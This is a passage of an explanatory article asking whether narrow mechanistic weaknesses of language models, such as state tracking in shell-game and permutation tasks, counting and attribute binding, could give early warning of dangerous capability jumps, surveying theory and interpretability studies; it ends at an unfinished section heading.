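# Narrow mechanistic limits as leading indicators of capability jumps

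## What it means to forecast from a narrow limit

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large collections of writing to predict how a text continues. Their abilities are uneven, and a model that writes working software can fail at a task a child can do. Researchers have traced some of these failures to a definite cause in a model's architecture, training data or internal mechanisms. A narrow limit is a specific, well-characterized weakness of this kind. If narrow limits hold back larger abilities, tracking them across model generations might show when a larger ability, especially a dangerous one, is about to appear.

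The shell game is a good first case. Someone puts a ball under one of three identical cups and swaps the cups in pairs, and the player has to say where the ball ended up. In text, the game is a starting position followed by a list of swaps: 1 with 2, then 2 with 3, and so on. *MET-Bench* (Cohen and Mooney, 2025) tested a range of models on games of ten swaps, where a blind guess is right 33.3% of the time. When the models had to answer immediately, GPT-4o got 33.0% right, GPT-4.1 got 32.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 35.4%.

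A model's failure to follow a ball under shuffled cups might help forecast its performance on longer tasks, though this may be reading too much into the failure. Repairing software or moving through a company's computer network also requires state tracking, the ability to keep a correct record of a situation as a sequence of actions changes it. A model that loses track of the ball within ten swaps will presumably lose its place in a task of a hundred steps. Once a later model can follow the ball, longer tasks should come within reach, so people who follow results on the cup task would have some advance notice.

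The same experiment casts doubt on that idea. Cohen and Mooney also ran the games with an added instruction to think step by step before answering, and the three models scored 98.2%, 99.8% and 100%, though nothing inside them had changed. Understanding why one instruction could matter so much requires a rough picture of how these programs work.

### How a language model produces an answer

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from any earlier token to a token's list, and a small network then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. One trip through all the layers is called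 a forward pass. This design is called the transformer, and most current language models use it or a variant.

Within one forward pass, information only travels up. The number of layers a signal passes through in sequence, the model's depth, therefore caps how many dependent steps the model can carry out before it has to answer. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, describe what this does to a changing situation: each updated record has to sit higher in the stack than the record it came from, until the layers run out. Attention is little help by itself, because it retrieves what stands in the text, and the ball's position after the seventh swap stands nowhere in the text. (Models can learn shortcuts that need far fewer layers than there are swaps, so the cap is looser than one swap per layer.)

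Recurrence is one way around this limit. A recurrent network carries a state forward from each step to the next, so the record left by one swap is ready when the next swap arrives. However, training generally has to go through the text in order, whereas a transformer can process all of it in parallel. Some newer recurrent designs partly avoid this drawback. Hybrid models mix attention layers with recurrent layers.

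The other way around the limit is chain of thought, intermediate reasoning that a model writes out and can then read back. Each token the model writes re-enters at the first layer, so a result such as "the ball is now under cup 3", which the model may have computed in a high layer, becomes ordinary text for the next forward pass. *Statler* (2023) gives an early demonstration with GPT-3 and the same three cups. The model did better when it wrote down the state after each swap than when it answered only at the end, and the advantage grew with the number of swaps. Developers now train many models, called reasoning models, to write such reasoning without being prompted.

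### What the forecast is for

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the event someone wants to forecast. Economists use the term for figures that tend to turn down before a recession. The interval between the warning and the event is the lead time, and a warning that no event follows is a false alarm.

The event being forecast is a capability jump, a large rise in success on a task between successive models or between checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The jumps that matter most for safety involve dangerous capabilities, those that could enable severe harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among them cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, as well as manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy. Developers have tried to define dangerous capabilities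 more precisely. OpenAI puts a model at its "Critical" cybersecurity threshold if the model can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

A recent jump of this kind occurred on the cyber ranges run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. These ranges are simulated computer networks on which AISI measures whether a model can conduct an attack from start to finish by itself. In April 2026, a model completed AISI's range for a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. AISI then built harder ranges, the hardest of which had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero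 Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on this range, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so these results show what the models can do, not what the public can get them to do. The range took five months to build, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it to remain unsolved for a lot longer.

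So the people best placed to foresee the jump did not expect it so soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies a lack of real-time indicators that would give early warning of rapid capability gains. Yet safety evaluators often proceed as if such indicators existed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that many arguments for a model's safety assume evaluators will observe precursors, components or signals before the full ability appears, in time to act. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), promises "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold" for this purpose. A narrow limit is an appealing basis for such an alert because tests for it can be cheap and involve no dangerous material, and researchers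 sometimes have a theory of why the limit exists.

### Five conditions

A forecast from a narrow limit to a larger ability holds only if all of the following are true:

1. The limit is real and well defined.
2. A test isolates it.
3. The target ability needs what the limit withholds, and models cannot get round it.
4. The limit lifts early enough before the target ability appears to leave time to act.
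5. The test adds information that general measures, such as average benchmark scores, lack.

Any one of these can fail while the other four hold, and that is enough to break the forecast.

A model's measured counting limit can depend heavily on how the items are formatted. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models strings of identical items and recorded the length up to which each model returned the exact total more often than not. Among the models whose limit they could locate, the median was 50 items and the maximum was 627. But one frontier model counted a row of the letter "a" up to 89 with commas between the letters, and only up to 19 with section signs between them. Across 16 models and 11 such formats, the choice of model accounted for about three quarters of the variance, so comparisons between very different models are fairly safe.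 Among six models of similar capacity, however, the model accounted for 39% and the format for 30%. The median capacity rose only 1.6-fold across the release years in the study, so anyone who tracks this limit across generations will often be comparing models with similar capacities, and can mistake the effect of a change in punctuation for progress.

Even with a clear definition, a model can pass the test without the ability it is meant to measure. The Perception Test, a video benchmark, includes real recordings of the shell game, and Google's Gemini-3-Pro scored 80% on them. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, found that in many of these clips one cup was transparent or looked different from the rest, so a single frame was enough to find the answer. On the 65 clips with three identical opaque cups and at least one swap, the same model scored 31%, no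 better than guessing. Someone relying on the 80% score would have wrongly concluded that the limit had lifted, and any forecast based on that conclusion would have been unfounded.

The third condition is probably the hardest to establish, and people who rely on it tend to confuse two inferences. If a long cyberattack requires state tracking, then a model that cannot track state cannot carry one out, which gives some reassurance while the limit persists. But the lifting of the limit means that an attack capability is imminent only if state tracking was the last missing ability, or close to it, and otherwise the warning is a false alarm.

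The cup game shows that even when a narrow limit persists, a model may be able to do the task that the limit seems to rule out. GPT-4.1's direct answers suggested that it could not handle ten swaps, but it got 99.8% when it had room to write. It could not track the ball within a single forward pass, and the task did not require that. Some limits are harder to work around. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median gain in counting capacity was zero, although the median pair used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Their explanation is that a chain of thought can only carry values that the model can name and find again, and in a row of identical items, nothing distinguishes the place where the model made a note halfway along. Counting is therefore a better candidate for a leading indicator, in that written reasoning is less likely to get around the limit.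 But Dai and Fan present the idea that long tasks need something like counting only as a hypothesis.

An otherwise sound forecast can fail because of timing. Barnett and Thiergart set out three cases. In the intended one, evaluators detect the precursor and put safeguards in place before the dangerous ability arrives. In another, the dangerous ability follows the precursor by less than the time between evaluations, so the warning comes late. In the worst case, the two arrive together, for instance because a third factor produces both. A general improvement in training could easily be such a factor.

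Short gaps are also plausible because some limits can be overcome quickly. Liu and Lee took an openly available video model, Molmo2, that scored near chance on their own version of the shell game. They trained it on 300 synthetic text examples to write out an object's path before answering. Training took three minutes on one chip, and accuracy rose to 91%. Molmo2 could already trace objects when asked to, so the training mostly taught it to use that skill to answer the question. That still leaves forecasters little lead time, since an outside observer would have seen a model near chance and had no reason to expect a change that week. Sometimes a limit can be overcome without any training. Barnett and Thiergart cite a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaw, until a different team gave the same model better tools and prompts and it exploited 71% at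 the first attempt.

A narrow test is worth running only if its score predicts something after general capability is held fixed. Newer models beat older ones on nearly everything, so almost any score, including an average over ordinary benchmarks, will rise in the years before a dangerous capability appears. Dai and Fan report one result that controls for general capability. Among the public benchmarks they examined, only the time horizon, published by the research group METR, still correlated with counting capacity after this control. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. The result is a correlation across existing models, and nobody has yet used it to predict a capability jump.

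### Three views of the matter

Some researchers think narrow limits can warn of capability jumps. In their view, a long task depends on a few basic operations, and a model that lacks one of them will fail whatever else it has learned. A quick test of that operation should therefore predict future capabilities better than another broad benchmark would. Dai and Fan come close to this view, but they offer their test as a way to check the idea and do not claim to have confirmed it.

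Others doubt that the jumps are real. A score that gives credit only for a perfect answer can stay near zero while the underlying skill improves steadily, and then rise sharply. If most apparent jumps arise this way, forecasters should switch to a smoother measure and extend its trend, which doesn't require a theory of narrow limits.

The last view is that the limits are real but can't predict when capabilities will jump, because developers work around them too easily. Chain of thought is the usual example. Mozer and colleagues regard it as an inefficient workaround for a structural deficiency and want recurrent designs instead, but even an inefficient workaround is enough to make a forecast wrong. Transformers can still have as much difficulty tracking changing states as theory predicts, while models that write out intermediate steps complete longer and longer tasks.

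## Why transformers struggle to track changing states

The cup game belongs to a family of problems in which a situation is always in one of a limited set of states and each action turns one state into another. Given a starting state s₀ and a list of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, the task is to find the final state sₙ, where each state sₜ is the result of applying aₜ to sₜ₋₁. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses a light switch as a small example. The switch has two states and one action that flips it, so it ends in its starting state only if the number of flips is even.

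Any two consecutive actions can be composed into a single action. A model can therefore compose all the actions first and then apply the result to the starting state, instead of updating the state after each action. This greatly affects what a transformer can do.

### Composing swaps

Suppose five cups hold balls A to E, and someone swaps cups 1 and 3 and then cups 3 and 5.

| | Cup 1 | Cup 2 | Cup 3 | Cup 4 | Cup 5 |
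|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | D | E |
| After swapping cups 1 and 3 | C | B | A | D | E |
| After swapping cups 3 and 5 | C | B | E | D | A |

A permutation records a rearrangement as a list of destinations, one for each starting cup. The swap of cups 1 and 3 is 32145, because the ball in cup 1 goes to cup 3, the ball in cup 3 goes to cup 1, and the others stay put. The swap of cups 3 and 5 is 12543. To compose the two, we follow each ball through both swaps. Ball A goes from cup 1 to cup 3 and then to cup 5, ball C goes from cup 3 to cup 1 and stays there, and ball E stays in cup 5 and then goes to cup 3. The composition is 52143, which matches the last row of the table.

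Doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives 32541, and ball A ends up in cup 3 instead of cup 5. A model that tracks which swaps occurred but ignores their order will get such cases wrong. Grouping the swaps differently doesn't change the result, so two people could each compose half of a long list and then combine their results, as long as they keep the halves in order.

Five cups can be rearranged in 120 ways, and mathematicians call this set of permutations S5. The 60 that an even number of swaps can produce form a smaller set called A5. The S5 word problem is to compute the composition of a sequence of permutations from S5, and the A5 word problem is the same task with A5. Other tasks contain these problems. For example, Merrill and colleagues proved that following the pieces on a chessboard is at least as hard as the S5 word problem if the text gives only the starting and target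 square of each move. Standard chess notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier.

### What the theorem rules out

Complexity theorists sort problems by how many rounds of work a solution needs when many simple operations can run at once. They model this with circuits, which are networks of small units called gates. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input is. Each gate can test whether enough of its inputs are 1 (at least 50, for example), and the number of gates can grow polynomially with the input's length. NC1 is the class of problems that circuits of simpler gates can solve when the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the input's length. NC1 contains every problem in TC0, and theorists widely conjecture that it contains others too.

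A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer runs in a fixed number of parallel steps. Merrill and Sabharwal used this in 2023 to prove that a transformer that stores its numbers with limited precision can solve only problems in TC0 in one forward pass. David Barrington had shown in the 1980s that the S5 word problem is among the hardest in NC1, because any other problem in NC1 can be translated into it. If the S5 word problem were in TC0, everything else in NC1 would be too, and the two classes would be the same. So if TC0 differs from NC1, no such transformer can follow five cups through swap lists of every length in a single forward pass.

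The test uses five cups because three are easier to track. Three cups have only six arrangements, and two running counts are enough to identify the current one: whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and how far the cups have rotated (zero, one or two places). Circuits can do both kinds of counting in a fixed number of rounds. No combination of such counts works for A5, the set of even permutations of five cups. A5 is a favorite test because it is the smallest set of permutations for which this is true.

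The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the models in Cohen and Mooney's shell games failed when they had to answer immediately. Those games had only three cups, and nothing in the theory prevents a transformer from solving them. More likely, training had not given the models a procedure for solving them.

### How far a fixed number of layers reaches

The theorem concerns transformers of fixed depth on inputs that grow without limit. Real tasks have finite length, and for any finite length a deep enough transformer exists. It doesn't have to be very deep, because composing permutations in any grouping gives the same result as long as their order is kept. Given 1,000 permutations, a model can compose neighboring pairs to get 500, compose those in pairs to get 250, and so on, reaching a single permutation after 10 rounds. A list of n permutations takes about log2(n) rounds, so doubling its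 length adds one round.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that transformers can carry out this scheme. Their construction needs four layers per round plus five more, so a list of 1,000 actions takes 45 layers. By the same formula, 32 layers are enough for about 60 actions and 80 layers for about 260,000. (The introduction to their paper gives 107 and 440,000, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

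They also checked whether training finds anything like this. They trained transformers with between 6 and 24 layers on 100 million A5 sequences, and recorded how far into a sequence each model kept at least 95% accuracy. For the best model at each depth, the results fit the line

depth = 4.8 × log2(n) − 15.8,

where n is the length reached. The line accounts for 93% of the variance. It implies about 23 actions at 6 layers and about 310 at 24, and extending it beyond the depths they tested gives about 1,000 actions at 32 layers. Roughly five extra layers double the reach. Making the layers wider helps far less. At a depth of six, doubling the width added only about seven actions.

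Forecasters can't use these results to predict when a capability jump will happen. The theorem holds for every transformer of fixed depth, past or future, so it doesn't distinguish one year's models from the next year's. The reachable length can change between generations. In these experiments it grew steadily with depth, and the limit did not disappear at any depth tested.

A forecaster could try to estimate a date from the fitted line, given the depth of coming models and the number of dependent updates that a dangerous task requires within one forward pass. The number of updates is probably harder to estimate. A model conducting a cyberattack reads the output of its commands and can write notes, so very little of the tracking may have to happen inside a single pass, and the theorem no longer applies once a model writes out enough intermediate steps.

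### What trained models do

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked inside transformers that had learned to compose permutations. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations, on three objects and on five, and trained small language models to output the state after every action. They then compared four procedures that the models might have learned:

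- A sequential procedure applies one more action in each layer.
- A fully parallel procedure finishes in a fixed number of layers.
- The associative algorithm is the pairing scheme: a layer's results cover two actions, the next layer's cover four, then eight, and so on.
- The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the total permutation is odd or even, meaning whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps to produce. That rules out half the possible answers, and a version of the pairing scheme settles the rest.

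Researchers can look for signs of each procedure by probing, which means training a simple classifier to read the current state from a model's internal numbers at a given layer. Under the sequential procedure, each layer should make the state readable for one more position in the sequence. Under the associative algorithm, the number of readable positions should double with each layer.

Probing can't show that the model uses the information, so Li and colleagues also used patching. They changed the first action of a sequence, which changed the correct answer. Then, at one layer, they copied in the internal numbers from the original run for every token up to a certain point. If the original answer came back, the copied numbers contained what the model was relying on. In a model that uses the associative algorithm, the number of tokens that have to be copied should roughly double with each layer,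 because each layer merges the first action into results stored further along the sequence.

The models fell into two groups, one matching the associative algorithm and the other the parity-associative algorithm. In the parity-associative group, probes could read the state's parity (odd or even) from early layers, well before the full state, and copying in activations at middle layers produced answers with the wrong parity. Li and colleagues found no sign of the sequential procedure or of the fully parallel one, even with three objects, where the parallel one is possible in theory. Other procedures could leave similar traces, so the match is good evidence but not proof that the models use these two algorithms.

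In some cases, a model that learned one algorithm differed from a model that learned the other only in the order of its training data. Models with the associative algorithm generally handled longer sequences. With either algorithm, accuracy was perfect up to about the length of the training sequences and then fell steeply. One model could therefore fail a test at a fixed length while another that handles only slightly longer sequences passes it, so it makes more sense to record the longest sequence each model can handle. It is still unknown whether models use either algorithm when they process ordinary language.

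The pairing scheme also needs actions that can be combined neatly before the state is known, and the actions in ordinary text often can't be. Mozer and colleagues describe a problem that appears well before a model runs out of layers. If a model computes a fact about the situation only in a deep layer, its shallow layers can't use that fact when they process later tokens.

Mozer and colleagues give the example of a short conversation with Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025. Fred takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. When asked about footwear, the model gave advice for a river bank, but when asked whether Fred would find an ATM at this bank, it answered that this was highly likely. Earlier work on another model, Gemma 2 9B, suggests why. In the shallow layers, the representation of "bank" still mixed both meanings, and only deeper layers resolved it to the river bank.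 The early layers processing the ATM question had no access to that conclusion and could fall back on the usual association between banks and cash. Mozer and colleagues add that newer models make this mistake much less often, although the architecture has the same structure, so the error is a poor guide to whether the underlying limit is still there.

Transformers do well despite these limits partly because much of what looks like state tracking is really retrieval. The relevant fact is stated somewhere in the text, and attention can fetch it. A state also often splits into independent parts. A model following two characters around a house can update each location separately, so each chain of updates is shorter than the full sequence of moves in the story.

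### How much training data it takes

A transformer with enough layers for a task still has to learn it from examples. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how many examples that takes. Their main task was to add up a list of numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. The order of the numbers doesn't matter, so this task is one of the easy cases in the theory, like the light switch. For each setting, they searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 training runs learned the task almost perfectly. The whole study took more than 200,000 runs. They compared a six-layer transformer with recurrent networks, including a single-layer LSTM, a design from 1997.

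The outcome depended heavily on what the training examples contained. These are the numbers of examples each model needed for remainders after division by 5, with lists of mixed lengths up to 20:

| What the examples contain | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final answer | Not learned | Not learned |
| Running totals, written out after the whole list | 1,700 | 68,100 |
| A running total at each number, as the model reads it | 2,000,000 | 80 |

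The bottom row is the most direct test of tracking a state inside the network, since the model has to produce each total without having written down the one before. On this test, the transformer needed 25,000 times as many examples as the LSTM. It did much better when it could write down the totals and read them back. The LSTM did worse in that format, probably because it had to keep the whole list in memory before writing anything. With each model in its best format, the transformer needed about 20 times as many examples, which seems a fairer measure of its overall disadvantage.

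Ebrahimi and colleagues also asked whether learning lists of one length helps with another. They added up the examples that separate models needed to learn one length each, then divided the total by the number a single model needed to learn all the lengths. A result above 1 means that the lengths share a method. For transformers that wrote out running totals, the result was 0.28, so a single model needed about three and a half times as much data as all the separate models combined. The transformers apparently learned a different solution for each length, and these solutions interfered with each other. On lists twice as long as any in training, the transformers scored close to chance in every setting. The LSTM trained on a running total at each number still got the remainders after division by 5 right. The pattern of sharing was similar for S5.

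These were small models on artificial tasks, and it is unknown how far the numbers carry over to tasks like following a program's execution. If they carry over even roughly, overcoming a state-tracking limit depends on how much training data of the right length and format a developer supplies. That is hard to forecast from outside, because a developer can change the data without changing anything visible about the model.

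### Recurrent models that share the limit

If depth is the problem, a model that carries a state forward from token to token ought to avoid it. State-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, appear to do exactly that. At each token they compute a new state from the old one:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ,

where hₜ is the state, xₜ is the input, and Aₜ and Bₜ are tables of numbers that determine how much of the old state to keep and how much of the input to add. There is no further operation, such as a threshold, between one step and the next. The update is linear, and this lets the hardware compute all the states in parallel during training.

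Merrill and colleagues proved that S4 and Mamba nevertheless stay within TC0, so they can't solve the S5 word problem, on the same condition as for transformers. S4 uses the same table A at every step, and a circuit can shortcut many repetitions of a fixed operation. Mamba's A changes with the input but is diagonal, so it multiplies each number in the state separately and never mixes it with the others. These multiplications give the same result in any order, but the S5 problem depends on the order of the swaps. Keeping A fixed or diagonal makes these models efficient to train, but it also prevents them from tracking state.

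In experiments on A5, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as sequences got longer, while a conventional recurrent network needed only one. The same happened with a different set of 60 operations, a task the theorem doesn't rule out for these architectures. Either they can't express the second task for some other reason, or they can and training fails to find the solution.

In *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026) have since worked out exactly which tasks diagonal models can do, without relying on any conjecture. A single layer can track a set of reversible actions at any length only if the order of the actions doesn't matter. A model with k layers can track the sets that break down into k stages of that kind. Three cups break down into two stages. One layer records whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and the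 other counts rotations in a direction that depends on the first layer. Five cups also have an odd-or-even stage, but no number of diagonal layers is enough to track them, because the remaining part, A5, can't be broken down further and the order of actions still matters in it.

Developers can avoid this limit by choosing other recurrent designs. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) brings back non-linear updates, which can express S5 but force training to go through the text step by step. *Kalman Linear Attention* (Shaj, Barker and colleagues, 2026) presents a non-linear update that still trains in parallel and solves the A5 task with one or two layers.

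A model can learn only what its design can express, and it may still fail to learn that. Shakerinava and colleagues wrote out a two-layer diagonal model that tracks three cups perfectly at any length. They then trained models of the same kind on sequences of up to 60 actions, and none reached 90% accuracy at length 100 or beyond. Conventional recurrent networks, which can express every task in the study, tracked three cups at length 1,000 but failed to extend to longer A5 sequences. When the researchers started training a diagonal model close to the solution they had written out, it learned the three-cup task and worked on sequences at least four times longer than those it had trained on. The diagonal models that failed had the same architecture as the one that succeeded, so a forecaster who knew only the design could not have told them apart.

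## How models bind attributes to objects, and where binding fails

A model can lose track of a situation even when nothing in it changes, if it fails at binding, which means representing which attribute belongs to which object. Suppose one picture shows a red square and a blue circle, and another shows a blue square and a red circle. A list of features would be the same for both: red, blue, square and circle. Practical work often requires binding too. For example, a model exploring a computer network has to keep track of which password belongs to which account.

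*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to measure this. It describes a scene with two yes-or-no lists, one for the features it contains and one for the objects, where an object is a combination such as "red square". Binding information is how much can be learned about the object list from a model's internal numbers. The paper also computes how much of that information goes beyond what the features alone would provide. For the two pictures above, knowing the four features leaves one yes-or-no question, or one bit. Crowded scenes leave far more open. In one of the paper's test sets, each picture holds 18 objects in six colors and six shapes. Specifying the objects takes 39.9 bits, and the features supply only 7.0 of them.

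The problem comes from the psychology of vision. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that people have to attend to items one at a time when only a combination of features identifies an object. If they can't, features should end up in the wrong combinations. When experimenters briefly flash blue As and red Bs, people do often report a blue B or a red A, an error psychologists call an illusory conjunction. According to *Illusory conjunctions and the cerebral hemispheres*, these errors are more frequent than reports of a feature that wasn't there, such as a green A, so the observers mostly saw the right features but paired them incorrectly.

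### Binding IDs

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studied the same problem in text. In a typical prompt, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and the question is which city Bob lives in. Training can supply the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the prompt links Bob to Thailand.

Their explanation is that the model gives each pair a tag, which they call a binding ID:

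1. The model numbers the pairs in order, whatever names and countries they contain.
2. It adds a vector (a list of numbers) for the first pair to its representation of Alice, and a partner vector to its representation of France. Bob and Thailand get the vectors for the second pair.
3. When the question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

In symbols, the representations of an entity e and an attribute a in pair number k are

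Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k) and Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k),

where the f terms stand for the content and the b terms for the tag.

If tags really are added in this way, it should be possible to swap them and leave the content alone. Feng and Steinhardt took the model's internal numbers for the second country in a prompt, subtracted those for the first, and averaged the result over 500 samples. The particular countries cancel out, which leaves the difference between the two tags. They then added this difference to France and subtracted it from Thailand. The model should now treat Alice as living in Bangkok. These are the shares of answers that still agreed with the original text, for a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters:

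| Change to the internal numbers | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Tags of the two countries swapped | 0% | 3% |
| Tags of the two people swapped | 0% | 1% |
| Both swaps at once | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same size, applied to the countries | 98% | 100% |

Swapping either set of tags reversed nearly every answer, and swapping both restored the correct answers. Random vectors had no effect, so the reversals don't come from merely disturbing the model. This is much stronger evidence than a probe could give, because it shows that the model uses the tags.

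The tags also carry over between tasks. In prompts with three pairs, where guessing is right a third of the time, the model reached 71% accuracy on the capitals task with tags from questions about colored shapes, and 88% with the task's own tags. When two tags were too similar, the model could no longer distinguish the pairs and scored about 50%. Binding could therefore fail in a model that has the mechanism if its tags are too similar.

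Feng and Steinhardt tested two families of models and found binding IDs only in the larger models. The swaps also worked better as model size increased. That trend looks promising for a forecaster, but even large models don't always use binding IDs. Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering format in which a model bound entities another way.

### Longer lists

Numbering the pairs works well for a list of two or three. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an answer. Suppose the text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves.

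- The positional mechanism looks up the fourth group, because Tim is in the fourth group.
- The lexical mechanism looks up the group that contains the word "Tim".
- The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to the word "tea" itself, which the model set up at an earlier stage.

All of these give the same answer, so ordinary testing can't distinguish them. The researchers ran the model on another text, in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asked what Ann loves. They copied the internal numbers at the last token from this run into the original one, just before the model retrieved its answer. If the copied numbers encoded "second group", the model would answer jam. If they encoded "Ann", it would answer ale, and if they were a pointer to "pie", it would answer pie.

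In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and the end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's answers, and many of the rest fell on groups near the right position, which suggests that the positional information there was imprecise. The other mechanisms helped there. Models relied mainly on the lexical mechanism when the answer was the last item in its group and on the reflexive one when it was the first. The reflexive mechanism's pointer makes sense because attention can't reach later words. When a model processes "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it hasn't reached "tea" yet, so it can't store anything about tea alongside Tim for a later question about who loves tea.

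The pattern held in nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, a formula that combined the three mechanisms matched the model's answer probabilities with a similarity of about 0.95 out of 1. A formula using only position scored 0.44, worse than treating every answer as equally likely (0.50). When the researchers put about 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional signal nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this may help explain why models tend to overlook facts in the middle of long documents.

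A binding test with two or three pairs therefore mostly measures the positional mechanism where it works best. A model could get every item right on such a test and still confuse the tenth entry in a list of 20. As with state tracking, it is more useful to record how long the input can get before the model fails. A binding test also has to vary the answer's position in the list.

### Binding in pictures

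Binding errors first drew wide attention in vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, gave four leading models of the time (GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) a search task from psychology. The models never missed a green circle among red circles, which can be found by color alone, even with 50 distractors. Finding a green L among red Ls and green Ts requires combining color and shape, and accuracy on that task fell substantially from about 90% with five objects as the researchers added more. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are only of historical interest.

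In a scene with a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, the first two objects share a color and the last two share a shape, so a model that mixes up the pairings may report a yellow X. When Campbell and colleagues asked models to describe whole scenes, errors rose with the number of such triplets. Image generators had the same trouble. Splitting an analogy puzzle into separate images, one for each pair of objects, raised how often GPT-4v reported all the features correctly from 85% to 100%.

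They argue that these errors are a side effect of a useful property. A model with a separate representation for every combination would be unlikely to confuse a red square with a blue one, but it would learn nothing about red triangles from seeing red squares. Mixing up features suggests that a model builds its representations of objects from shared parts. More training on crowded pictures might remove the errors by teaching the model particular combinations, which would make it worse at handling new ones.

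A model could make binding errors because it never records which attributes belong to which objects, or because it records these pairings but fails to retrieve them. Measurements by Huang and colleagues suggest that retrieval is the problem, at least for the part of the system that first processes the picture. They studied DINOv2, a vision transformer that represents a picture as one token per patch, plus one token that summarizes the whole picture. Their best probe recovered 48.5% of the binding information from the summary token and 92.2% from the full set of patch tokens. Vision-language models generally receive all the patch tokens, so they should have access to most of the pairings, though they may not use them.

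*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) traced the retrieval step in one such model, Qwen2-VL-7B. The model was given a caption to complete that described every object in a picture except one. It first computed the remaining object's location, and a few layers later it used that location to retrieve the object's color and shape. Location plays the role that the numbered tags play in text. When the researchers swapped the location signals of two objects in a simpler color-naming task, the model gave the other object's color in 93% to 99% of cases.

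These location signals were weaker in pictures where objects shared features, and the model makes the most errors on those pictures. To check whether the weak signals caused the errors, Assouel and colleagues replaced them with average signals for the same location taken from easier pictures. With nine objects, accuracy was 99% on easy pictures and 89% on hard ones, and the replacement raised accuracy on the hard ones to 94%. With 16 objects, accuracy was 79% on easy pictures and 59% on hard ones, which rose to 70%. Weak location signals therefore explain roughly half of the loss in this model. The cause of the rest is unknown, and so is the reason shared features weaken the signals.

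People get around the problem by looking at one object at a time, and some models can learn to do something similar. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell et al., 2026) examines Molmo, a model that writes down each object's coordinates before answering. Its developers trained it only on the written coordinates, yet its attention also moved from object to object. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with that for a later one, the model continued from the later object and skipped those in between. It evidently recorded how far it had got, which is a small case of state tracking.

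Two versions of another model, Qwen2.5-VL, learned to count up to 10 objects and were then tested on pictures with 11 to 15. The version trained to answer directly did well on the familiar range but fell to 0% accuracy on the larger counts, while the version trained to point first kept working. In a search task, the direct version learned to find a single target but did worse when a picture contained several, although more targets ought to make the search easier. It had apparently picked up some regularity in the training pictures instead of learning to search.

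Letting a model write before it answers may not be enough. Campbell and colleagues had already told their models to describe each shape before answering, and the models still made errors. The coordinates, the extra training, or both must have made the difference. But Haputhanthri and colleagues had to generate example traces for each task, and both versions struggled on photographs of real scenes, even with counts they had trained on.

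### Is binding an architectural limit?

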